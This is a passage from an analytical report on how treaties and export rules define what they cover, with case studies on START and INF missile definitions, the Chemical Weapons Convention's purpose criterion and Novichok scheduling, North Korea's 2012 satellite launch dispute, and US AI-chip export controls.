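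START also changed the baseline. A missile was new if it differed sufficiently from "each type declared previously", so each newly declared type became another baseline for comparison. A state could still depart far from its 1991 designs in steps of 10 percent, but at each step it had to declare a new type, notify the other side and exhibit the missile. A modification below the thresholds was at most a "variant" of the existing type and did not become a separate baseline. The treaty may still have allowed weight to increase gradually without a new declaration, because the annex defines a type's launch-weight as the maximum demonstrated in its flight tests. Read literally, this means that a slightly heavier variant would raise the figure against which the next one was measured.

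### Warheads counted by type

An inspector can't open every missile to count its warheads, so START I attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile. If the data memorandum attached to the treaty gave a type ten warheads, 50 deployed missiles of that type used up 500 of the 6,000 warheads each state could have, even if each missile carried only six. For a new type, the number was the most reentry vehicles the state had flight-tested it with. If a missile in a test went through the manoeuvre for releasing a reentry vehicle, that counted as releasing one, even if it didn't.

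A state might still test a large missile with two warheads and plan to add more. START I therefore set a minimum warhead count for most new types, equal to 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A new missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and reentry vehicles of 300 kilograms would count as at least five warheads (1,600 ÷ 300 = 5.3), even if it had flown with only two. SALT II's rule on warhead weight guarded against the same evasion, but it would have prohibited the missile instead of raising the state's warhead count.

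SALT II had already used attribution for launchers. If a state tested one launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of such missiles. The treaty also counted every silo this way at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two Soviet missile fields where the United States could not reliably tell the silos apart.

Attributing a set number of warheads to each missile type overstates the forces of a state that has removed some, so START I permitted limited corrections. Each state could lower the numbers attributed to some existing types by up to 1,250 warheads in total. If it took more than two warheads off a missile (or any off an American Minuteman III), it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one. Reclassifying Soviet personnel carriers similarly required changes to their ammunition racks.

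### Data exchange, telemetry and exhibitions

START I also supplied the figures whose absence had made the SS-25 so hard to judge. The two states exchanged data on their missiles in the memorandum and notified each other of changes. Each then had to hold "technical characteristics exhibitions", where the other's inspectors examined a missile of each type and variant and checked its measurements, including those of the first stage, against the declared data.

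Weight is harder to check at an exhibition, so the treaty also required each state to broadcast all telemetry from its test flights without encryption or jamming. Afterwards, the state had to hand over recordings and the data needed to interpret them. It could encrypt or withhold readings on at most eleven flights a year.

These rules work only if both sides agree what kind of weapon they are measuring. Percentages based on ICBMs can't be used to classify a nuclear-powered torpedo, for example. New START, the 2010 successor that expired in February 2026, had a procedure for discussing each "new kind" of strategic weapon. In *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, Vaddi and Acton (2020) considered this procedure too weak. They proposed that new kinds should count automatically, leaving the parties to negotiate only how to apply the rules. They also wanted the parties to agree on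 illustrative lists of what would and would not qualify. The proposal would remove the incentive to stall, but it would also require each government to accept limits on weapons it had not yet thought of.

### The INF Treaty's list and its range limits

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapons, so it mattered less whether one missile was a version of another. It prohibited ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the parties eliminated all their existing ones by 1991 (Schneider 2026, *The INF Treaty and New START*). The volume collects papers that Schneider, a fierce critic of Russian compliance, has published since 2014.

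The INF Treaty named the existing missiles to be eliminated, including the American Pershing II and the Soviet SS-20, and applied range limits to any missile not on the list. Naming the Soviet SS-23 avoided a potential dispute over its range, which the Soviet military gave as 400 kilometres. That figure would have put the missile outside the ban if the treaty had relied on range alone.

The treaty defined the range of an unlisted ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. For an unlisted cruise missile, range was the distance it could cover in its standard design mode until its fuel ran out, a formula that SALT II and START I also used. A state could therefore keep a ballistic missile outside the INF Treaty by testing it once beyond 5,500 kilometres, which made it an ICBM, even if it was better suited to nearer targets. Schneider lists Russia's RS-26, which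 he sees as a replacement for the SS-20, among the cases of violation or circumvention. He defines circumvention as exploiting a loophole in the text.

Checking whether a missile belonged to a permitted type could also cause disputes. American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory had the right to image the contents of canisters leaving the plant, because the permitted SS-25 looked similar to the banned SS-20 from the outside. In December 1993 Russia sent out what it called a training model of the "RS-12M Variant 2" and refused to allow the full inspection. Russia had named the missile as another version of the SS-25, while the Americans called it the SS-X-27. Schneider reports that the two governments settled the dispute by limiting the right to "selective imaging".

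### The 9M729 dispute

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a ground-launched cruise missile of prohibited range, but did not publicly name it. Schneider wrote that February that it was "almost certainly" the R-500, a cruise missile for the Iskander launcher. He based this on photographs and on Russian press reports that gave the R-500 two to six times the permitted range. In late 2017 American officials identified the missile as the 9M729. The mistake is understandable, because Russia says the 9M729 is closely related to the R-500, which it calls the 9M728. It also shows that outsiders could establish little from photographs and press reports.

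Russia admitted that the 9M729 existed and said it was a modernised 9M728 with a more powerful warhead and better guidance. It said the heavier warhead had reduced the maximum range from 490 to 480 kilometres. In November 2018, US Director of National Intelligence Dan Coats said that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flown the same missile to shorter distances from a mobile one. The INF Treaty allowed long flights from fixed test launchers for missiles not meant for use on land. Each series of tests could therefore look legal, but together they would have given Russia a prohibited weapon.

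The Russian defence ministry displayed the missile's launcher and canister near Moscow on 23 January 2019 and invited foreign officials. The Americans did not attend, arguing that a static display could not establish how far the missile could fly.

They were right, because a visitor can see the size of a canister and count the tubes on a launcher but cannot judge a cruise missile's range from these. The range depends on how much fuel the missile holds, how quickly the engine burns it, what the warhead weighs, and how high and fast the missile flies. Even if Russia had shown the fuel tank, visitors would still have had to trust that the missile on show was the same as those in service. START exhibitions were more useful because inspectors checked measurable features against data exchanged beforehand and had recordings of the flights. The INF Treaty's data covered only the missiles it abolished,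 and its inspections had ended in 2001.

The 9M729's resemblance to the 9M728 could not have settled the question either. Under SALT II it would have mattered whether the 9M729 was a modified version of an old missile, but under the INF Treaty even a close copy of a legal missile was illegal if it could fly 500 kilometres. Coats gave details to support the accusation, but the United States did not publish the flight data behind them, so outsiders had to choose between two governments' claims. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. In October 2025, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If that is accurate, the Russian figure was far too low.

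### How wide a tolerance should be

The SS-25 dispute suggests that negotiators should set a tolerance wider than the likely error in measuring both the old object and the new one. The five percent tolerance was smaller than the uncertainty in American estimates of the SS-13. However, a wider tolerance lets the owner make larger changes without the object counting as new. Better data on both objects allow negotiators to set a narrower tolerance.

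A tolerance limits how much a modified missile can differ from the one it is compared with, but only a fixed baseline can limit the total change over successive modifications. The European Commission's guidance on modified AI models sets its threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute, so it also depends on which model counts as the original. A fixed baseline becomes less useful as the old designs disappear, so START I let the parties add new designs to the baseline by declaration.

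A shared database provides the baseline figures for each missile. Without one, the Soviet Union could reject American estimates of the SS-13 without offering a figure of its own. Once a state has declared a missile's length or weight, the other side can expose a false declaration by examining a single missile. This works only for the properties that the parties thought to record, and nobody had recorded the 9M729's fuel capacity.

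## Definitions by purpose: nerve agents and North Korea's 2012 satellite launch

A treaty can classify missiles by length, weight or range because hardly anyone outside a government needs an ICBM, but many poisonous chemicals have everyday uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and attackers in Syria have used it as a weapon. Coverage under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, therefore depends on what a chemical is for. Renaming something should not exempt it from a definition based on purpose, but somebody still has to establish the purpose. The same problem arose in 2012, when the United States and North Korea disagreed about whether a rocket carrying a satellite was a missile.

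### What Article II covers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the convention and publishes its text. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them, whatever its origin or method of production. Toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities also fit those purposes. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion.

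The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't depend on their toxicity, so they can stock a poisonous rocket fuel but can't keep the same liquid to poison troops. The rule covers every toxic chemical unless an exception applies, so it covers a newly invented poison from the start. Calling a nerve agent a pesticide doesn't exempt it if the state means to use it on people.

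The condition on types and quantities gives outsiders something to check. Suppose a defence laboratory says it keeps a nerve agent for testing gas masks. A few grams would fit that explanation, but two tonnes would be too much for it, so the stock would be a chemical weapon even if nobody could prove a plan to use it.

The definition of a weapons production facility relies on a similar test. It covers equipment for making the agents on the convention's strictest list, or any other chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. Plants that can make less than one tonne are exempt. Officials can estimate civilian demand for a chemical much more easily than they can establish a government's intentions.

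### The schedules and the Novichok agents

An annex to the convention lists chemicals in three schedules, some by name and some as families with a common molecular structure. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic agents known from weapons programmes and their key precursors. Article II describes the schedules as lists "for the application of verification measures". A state may hold small amounts of a Schedule 1 chemical for permitted purposes, but inspectors monitor these down to the milligram, according to the magazine Chemistry World.

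The convention prohibits chemical weapons whether or not its schedules list the chemicals used in them. It prohibited the Novichok agents, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, as weapons from the day it entered into force, but they were not added to Schedule 1 until 23 years later. Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* is therefore misleading when it describes Schedule 1 as the list of what the convention prohibits.

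On 4 March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. The same chemical killed one person in a second incident that June. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, and Russia called the accusation unfounded. OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity from its molecular structure, so the finding didn't depend on the chemical's name. Kelle (2022) notes in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's report did not call it a Novichok.

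The attack already breached the convention, as did the use of chlorine in Syria, which the schedules don't list either. A state that held Novichok agents as weapons also had to declare and destroy them. Britain accused Russia of failing to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s, which would have been a breach even though Schedule 1 didn't list Novichok agents.

The missing entry affected routine monitoring. A laboratory could make a Novichok agent for research on protective equipment without its government having to declare the work under the Schedule 1 rules. The government could send a sample abroad without notifying the OPCW, and inspectors had no routine reason to ask about it. The gap was partial, because some of the chemicals later added to Schedule 1 already fell under Schedule 2, which has lighter controls.

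Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia objected and made five proposals of its own, one of which it later dropped. On 27 November 2019 the convention's members adopted the joint proposal and Russia's remaining four by consensus. These were the first changes to the schedules since 1997, and they took effect on 7 June 2020.

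According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), states had to start notifying the OPCW of transfers of the added chemicals from that day. A state that wanted an existing undeclared facility to keep working with these chemicals in 2021 had to declare it by 2 October 2020 and admit inspectors. The state's first report on past activities covered only the period from 7 June, so these rules did not oblige anyone to reveal earlier research. The guidance does not cover the separate duties to declare and destroy chemical weapons.

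Adding the agents placed little or no burden on civilian industry, at least in Australia. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from the country's chemical weapons regulator, ASNO, reports that nobody there had ever shown an interest in producing, processing or consuming them. By contrast, the water industry could hardly operate if a state had to account for every milligram of chlorine, as it must for a Schedule 1 chemical.

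Even a very broad list entry can miss something. Kelle estimates that the joint proposal covered at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. Yet in August 2020, soon after the amendments took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on the schedules, though it was still a chemical weapon under Article II.

### Proving what a chemical is for

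Once someone has used a nerve agent on a person, its purpose is no longer in doubt. The dispute is then about who used it, which the general purpose criterion cannot settle. After the Navalny poisoning, Russia proposed a visit by OPCW experts, but it never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia for clarification, and Kelle describes the reply as a lengthy compilation of documents that did not address their concerns. The convention's members could have requested a challenge inspection, the strongest tool it gives them for checking compliance, but Kelle doubts that this would have established who was responsible and expects that it would have divided the members further.

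A chemical's purpose is much harder to judge before anyone uses it. The same substance may be stored as a medicine or as a weapon, and inspectors cannot tell which by testing a sample. They would need military plans, purchase orders or evidence of filled munitions. Large or unexplained quantities can replace some of this evidence, but an assassin needs very little poison, and a small amount is also consistent with laboratory research.

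The convention deals with this difficulty by separating two tasks. The purpose criterion decides what is legal, while the schedules tell inspectors which chemicals deserve attention before anyone has shown a hostile purpose. The schedules can be incomplete without making an unlisted weapon legal. A purpose criterion without such a list would leave inspectors with no obvious place to start. (A draft treaty on superintelligence, discussed later, would ease the problem of proof by presuming a developer's aim.)

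Kelle recommends that states reaffirm the general purpose criterion and make clear that it covers more than weapons for use between states. The convention was mostly negotiated in the 1980s, when governments were mainly worried about war. A reaffirmation would discourage claims that the convention doesn't cover political assassinations, but it would not help investigators trace the poison.

### The two statements of 29 February 2012

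North Korea defined missiles by their purpose to narrow a commitment. It had promised to stop launching long-range missiles, but argued that a rocket carrying a peaceful satellite was not a missile.

American and North Korean diplomats met in Beijing on 23 and 24 February 2012. They did not draft a joint text. Five days later each government published its own account, and American officials began to speak of a "Leap Day" agreement. The U.S. State Department's *US Statement on US-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (2012) and the North Korean foreign ministry's statement differ on several points (DPRK is North Korea's official abbreviation):

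| | US statement | North Korean statement |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | moratorium on long-range missile launches | moratorium on long-range missile launches |
| Nuclear tests | moratorium | moratorium |
| Yongbyon nuclear site | moratorium on nuclear activities, including uranium enrichment | moratorium on uranium enrichment |
| International inspectors | monitor the enrichment moratorium and confirm that a reactor is disabled | monitor the enrichment moratorium |
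| Duration | not stated | "while productive dialogues continue" |
| Food aid | 240,000 tonnes, after talks on administrative details | 240,000 tonnes, after talks on administrative details |
| Later talks | no agenda stated | priority for lifting sanctions and supplying light-water reactors |

Reporters noticed the differences at once and asked about the reactor and plutonium. Victoria Nuland, the State Department's spokeswoman, replied that she saw no difference except the missing reference to the reactor, and that both governments knew what North Korea had agreed to. But the arrangement broke down over missiles, on which the two statements had the same wording.

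The 2012 statements were worded more narrowly than an earlier promise. Arms Control Wonk's *Long Range Missiles Of Any Kind* (2012), by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, points out that a joint communiqué in 2000 had referred to long-range missile launches "of any kind". Neither 2012 statement included those words. Lewis thinks the words probably covered space launches, but he could not be sure because he had no access to the negotiating record.

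North Korea had relied on a new label before. Its 1992 declaration with South Korea prohibited nuclear reprocessing facilities, which separate plutonium from used fuel. When South Korean officials objected that May to construction at Yongbyon, North Korea answered that the building was a "radiochemical laboratory". Lewis cites the episode in Arms Control Wonk's *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012) as a reason to read North Korean texts closely.

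### From the announcement to the failed launch

On 16 March 2012 North Korea announced that it would put an observation satellite, Kwangmyongsong-3, into orbit between 12 and 16 April. The launch would mark the centenary of the birth of Kim Il Sung, the country's founder. North Korea planned to use an Unha-3, which the American Forces Press Service (2012) called a long-range rocket. The day before the announcement, Mark Fitzpatrick, a non-proliferation specialist, had predicted trouble because North Korea did not regard space rockets as missiles.

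Nuland told reporters that the United States had "made clear unequivocally" during the talks that any satellite launch would be a deal-breaker, according to the Arms Control Association (2012). In *U.S. Should Not Apply Double Standards to DPRK's Satellite Launch* (2012), a statement carried by the state news agency KCNA, North Korea's foreign ministry argued that the moratorium covered missile launches and not any "launch with the use of ballistic missile technology". It said North Korean diplomats had consistently made this point in the talks.

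Both accounts can be true, because each delegation may have told the other how it read the words without accepting the other's reading. Lewis wrote that he was still waiting for an American official to claim that North Korea had agreed to count space launches as missile launches. In the Hudson Institute's *Unpacking the DPRK-U.S. Leap Day Agreement* (2012), Christopher Ford also found no evidence of such an agreement, although he thought the North Korean argument silly and did not doubt that the Americans had stated their position.

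Brookings' *North Korea* called the planned launch a clear violation of the February agreement. The purpose of the moratorium supports this view, because launching a satellite gives a country experience with engines, guidance and stage separation, which long-range missiles also need, although it doesn't test whether a warhead can survive re-entry. But North Korea had stated its reading of the agreement in advance, and the United States had accepted wording that did not exclude it, so the texts alone do not show that North Korea broke its pledge.

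North Korea also had to comply with UN Security Council resolutions, however it read the pledge. Resolution 1718 of 2006 demanded that it not launch another "ballistic missile", and Council members had already disagreed over whether this covered satellite launches. When North Korea fired a rocket in April 2009 and said that it carried a satellite, China and Russia argued that the launch was legal unless there turned out to be no satellite on board. Japan, the United States and European members replied that the resolution prohibited any use of ballistic missile technology, as Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 1* explains. The Council then condemned the launch as contrary to resolution 1718.

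After a North Korean nuclear test in May 2009, the UN Security Council (2009) adopted resolution 1874, which demanded that the country not conduct "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Under this wording, North Korea could no longer avoid the ban by putting a satellite on the rocket. American diplomats discussing a moratorium in Beijing in 2012 could have copied the wording, which their government had helped to draft. Ford found it hard to understand why they had not.

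If the negotiators had insisted on the wording of resolution 1874, North Korea might have refused, and the United States would have lost the prospect of inspections at Yongbyon. But a refusal in February would have revealed the disagreement before anyone announced a deal.

The United States suspended the food aid in March. The Unha-3 flew on 13 April and reportedly rose for less than two minutes before it exploded and fell into the sea (UN News, *Security Council strongly condemns DPR Korea’s satellite launch attempt*, 2012). Three days later the Security Council declared that any launch using ballistic missile technology violated its resolutions, "even if characterized as a satellite launch or space launch vehicle" (United Nations, *Security Council Condemns Democratic People’s Republic of Korea’s Satellite Launch*, 2012). North Korea rejected the statement within 24 hours (Snyder, *Tough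 UN Presidential Statement and North Korea’s Defiant Response*, 2012), and by then the February arrangement had collapsed.

### What the technology-based wording solves and what it prohibits

A purpose criterion would not have settled the dispute over the Unha-3. If the February statements had prohibited "any launch intended to develop long-range missiles", North Korea would have answered that it intended to observe the earth. It had already invited foreign experts and journalists, including NASA specialists, to watch. They could have confirmed that the rocket carried a satellite, but not that North Korea's military engineers had no interest in the flight. A launch can serve both purposes, and outsiders may not be able to obtain any document that shows which one mattered more to the government.

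The argument China and Russia made in 2009 had a similar problem. It made legality depend on whether the rocket had carried a satellite, which Security Council Report noted might take some time to determine. Even a clear answer would have identified only the payload, but the other states were worried about the rocket.

Under resolution 1874, a rocket's payload and stated purpose are irrelevant. Other governments can observe a large rocket from a distance, and they need to show only that it used ballistic missile technology. The resolution doesn't specify how much a rocket must share with a missile, so governments might still disagree about a small research rocket. But it obviously covered a launcher as large as the Unha-3, and North Korea assumed in its complaint about the resolution that satellite launches were covered.

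That complaint is partly justified. KCNA's *DPRK Foreign Ministry Spokesman on Launch of Working Satellite* (2012) objects that a ban based on missile technology would deprive the country of satellite launches "for good". This is correct while the ban lasts, because rockets that can reach orbit use much the same technology as long-range missiles. The resolution therefore prohibits North Korea from launching a satellite to monitor its harvests as well as from testing a missile. North Korea also argued that international space law gives every state a right to peaceful launches and takes precedence over the Council's resolutions. This legal argument is weak, because the UN Charter gives its own obligations priority over those in other treaties.

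KCNA also complained of double standards because other countries launch satellites routinely. The Council had defined the activity widely but the actor very narrowly, by naming a single state. Applying the same words to every country would end most spaceflight. Limiting them to one country with a nuclear weapons programme prevents far less legitimate activity, but that country bears the whole burden and has a reason to call the rule unfair.

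The resolution did not bar North Korea from owning a satellite. Ford suggested that another country, perhaps China, might offer to launch Kwangmyongsong-3, which would have given North Korea its pictures of the earth without testing a rocket. But its foreign ministry had presented the launch as an achievement of the country's "indigenous technology", which a Chinese rocket could not have demonstrated.

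## US chip export controls: renamed companies and redesigned chips

American export controls on AI chips for China combine names with technical descriptions, as the Security Council's rule for North Korea did, but they name hundreds of companies rather than one state and define the chips by their performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the controls on 7 October 2022 to keep advanced processors out of Chinese military programmes. It has revised them repeatedly, partly because Chinese buyers could use unlisted companies and partly because American chipmakers could design products that fell just outside the definition.

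### How the Entity List identifies a company

The Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive American goods and technology without a licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often refuses. BIS created the list in 1997 to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and later widened it to other threats. A committee of officials from several departments adds an organisation by majority vote if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it endangers US national security or foreign policy interests. Removing an organisation takes a unanimous vote, according to *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (Federal Register, 2025).

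An entry gives the organisation's name, its known aliases and its addresses. BIS has also listed some addresses by themselves, because companies linked to diverted goods kept using them. A listed company that changes its name is still the same legal person, so the restrictions still apply. But an exporter may miss the listing if it searches for the new name before BIS has recorded it as an alias.

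Separate legal entities were harder to cover. BIS applied each entry to the listed organisation and to any part of it that was not "legally distinct". An entry therefore covered a branch office, even one trading under another name, but not a separately registered subsidiary unless BIS listed that too. According to the Federal Register notice, a listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it, and BIS then had to publish another rule to add that firm.

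### Inspur and Nettrix

BIS listed Inspur Group, a large Chinese computer company, in March 2023, but its subsidiaries stayed off the list for two years. In March 2025 BIS added six of them, including the group's main server maker and a company in Taiwan, and said they had helped develop supercomputers and AI for military use. Their link to Inspur was already public. Inspur had most of its subsidiaries before the 2023 listing, so the case doesn't show that it arranged them to escape the controls.

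BIS listed Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, in June 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded a new server maker, Nettrix, within months of the listing, and that it had become one of China's largest producers of AI servers. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025 and said that it had provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon. The founders' background and the timing suggest that they wanted a company free of Sugon's restrictions, but they could also have seen a gap in the market after Sugon lost its American suppliers. BIS's statement is an administrative finding that no court has tested.

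The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, is weaker still. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) refers only to allegations that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several federal agencies had wanted to list the company, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). When controls rely on a list of names, a company can keep trading until officials agree to add it.

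### Adding up the owners

BIS tried to solve this problem in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own at least 50 percent. BIS took this threshold from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

It also covers chains of companies, since a company that crosses the 50 percent line then counts as a restricted owner itself. In the table below, A and B are on the Entity List and the other companies are not. The first two rows follow BIS's example.

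| Company | Owners | Share that counts | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A 35%, B 15%, others 50% | 35 + 15 = 50% | yes |
| D | C 50%, others 50% | 50% | yes |
| E | D 30%, A 20%, others 50% | 30 + 20 = 50% | yes |
| F | A 49%, others 51% | 49% | no |

The rule counts C's stake in D in full instead of multiplying shares along the chain. D is therefore restricted, even though A and B together have an economic interest of only 25 percent in it (half of C's half). If shares were multiplied, a listed company could escape the restrictions by placing one half-owned company beneath another. BIS applies the strictest terms that any of the listed owners faces, so C cannot rely on B's milder restrictions.

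Company F shows the weakness of any fixed threshold. A could sell 1 percent of a half-owned subsidiary and still appoint its directors. National Law Review points out that the rule depends on ownership, not control, and that it leaves out companies registered in the United States. BIS kept two safeguards. It can still list a company like F by name, and it told exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign. It also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. A lower one would have helped with Inspur, because the group held only about a third of the shares in its main server maker. BIS would still have had to list that company by name even if the Affiliates Rule had existed in 2023. (Some American state laws on AI use affiliates differently, by adding their revenue together to decide whether a developer is large enough to be covered.)

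Any ownership threshold would probably have failed to cover Nettrix, since a listed company does not automatically own a firm that its former managers founded.

### The objection about hidden owners

An exporter can search a list of names in seconds, but to calculate ownership it may have to buy commercial data or persuade the customer to disclose its shareholders. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026) warns that the rule imposes strict liability, so exporters can be penalised for a forbidden sale even if they didn't know who owned the buyer. Their ignorance may reduce the penalty. BIS expected the Entity List part of the rule to produce only about 170 extra licence applications a year, so most of the burden would come from checking customers who turn out to be unrestricted.

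BIS acknowledged that ownership records are often incomplete, especially for private companies, but said that exporters already had to make the same calculation for financial sanctions and that commercial services could help them. It also added a warning to its guidance, Red Flag 29, for when an exporter knows that a listed organisation owns part of a customer but can't find out how much. The exporter must then determine the share, obtain a licence or find an exception before shipping.

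That answer is good when the exporter knows the listed owner but not the percentage it holds. It is much weaker when a nominee holds the shares and nothing in the records points to a listed company. The exporter then sees no red flag but still risks a penalty. BIS could justify this by arguing that exporters are better placed than the government to question their customers, and that excusing ignorance would reward those who asked the fewest questions.

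### The suspension and the separate rule for chips

The Affiliates Rule applied for six weeks, from 29 September to 9 November 2025. The United States then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. During the suspension, the old "legally distinct" test applied again (JD Supra, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025).

The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026. The day before, BIS published an extension of the suspension to 10 January 2027, without changing the rule (Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026). BIS gave no detailed reason, but the new date matches the extended truce, under which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. An unlisted, legally distinct subsidiary therefore remains outside the Entity List for now, whoever owns it.

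Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says that exporters' duty under Red Flag 29 continues during the suspension. But BIS had placed Red Flag 29 in part 732 of its regulations, and the Federal Register notice of November 2025 suspends the Affiliates Rule's amendments to part 732. The notice therefore seems to have lifted this duty, although it is safer for exporters to keep checking.

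The suspension did not affect a separate test for advanced chips. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, wherever the company itself is located. The same applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or the other countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered even if neither is on the Entity List.

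Some exporters evidently misunderstood this. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce a broader set of chip rules, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later it issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) to confirm that the headquarters test still applied. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* presented the guidance as a new restriction. It also repeated a report that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, perhaps hundreds of thousands of them, an estimate that came from one unnamed source. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes the requirement as continuously in force since 2023, so such purchases would have needed a licence at the time.

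The headquarters test is simpler than the Affiliates Rule because it covers a class of owners and needs no list. It also covers many companies that have done nothing suspicious, and it applies only to chips that meet BIS's technical definition of an advanced chip. Exporters could send less powerful chips to an unlisted Chinese subsidiary without a licence unless another restriction applied, such as the one on supercomputers.

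### The 2022 thresholds and the A800

The October 2022 rule used two measurements. The first is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second is link speed, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results.

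A chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 4,800 for processing power and had a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100's link speed was exactly 600, so Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by lowering that figure alone. In late 2022 it began selling the A800 in China, with the same processing power and a link speed of 400. It later made the H800 from its more powerful H100 in much the same way.

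The slower links made training on many chips less efficient, but engineers could recover part of the loss by arranging the work so the chips exchanged less data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Density and the H20

In October 2023, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) amended the definition. It dropped link speed, kept the first measurement under the name total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence for export to China if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. The new definition covered the A800 and the H800 regardless of their link speed.

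The density threshold prevents a seller from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones to avoid the licence requirement. Suppose a company designs a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres. Its TPP is below 4,800, and four of these chips would together match an H100. But its density is 8, so it needs a licence. To bring the density below 5.92, the company would have to spread the same performance over at least 676 square millimetres of silicon, which would make each chip more expensive.

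BIS also required sellers to report slightly weaker chips before exporting them. This rule covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this range a "grey zone", whose chips could become subject to licensing. Advance notice is a sensible response to redesigned chips, because the government learns of a borderline product before customers have it.

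Nvidia's next product for China was outside the grey zone as well. The H20 had a TPP of 2,368, just over 1 percent below the limit of 2,400, and a density of about 2.9. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) describes it as a cut-down chip that Nvidia created to fit under the restrictions. The cuts did not affect everything:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
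|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

With link speed no longer in the definition, Nvidia gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, along with faster memory than the H100. Memory speed matters most when a finished model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that in 17.5 milliseconds, which allows at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds, so it is limited to 48. The H20 is therefore faster at this task, despite having only 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. The H100 is faster when serving many users at once,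 since it can then use each reading of the parameters for many calculations, and it is far better for training.

### Why one measurement invites redesign

A chip's usefulness depends on its processing power, memory and links to other chips, but a threshold usually measures only one or two of these. A designer can reduce the measured property until the chip is just outside the rule, and use the money or silicon saved for something else. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both of its limits, so a designer could avoid it by getting under either one. A rule that covers chips exceeding either limit is harder to design around, but it also covers more products that nobody is worried about. The 2023 rule restricted Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, and Nvidia responded with a version that had about a tenth fewer processing cores.

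Selling such products was lawful because a licence requirement applies only to the items it describes, and exporters have no general duty to withhold everything that might frustrate the government's aims. Treaty parties must perform their promises in good faith, but Nvidia had made no promise. BIS forbids acting with intent to evade its rules, for example by falsifying a customer's identity, but the licence rule doesn't cover chips below the threshold, and Nvidia sold these chips openly. If officials could punish a company for coming too close to a published number, companies couldn't know what they were allowed to sell.

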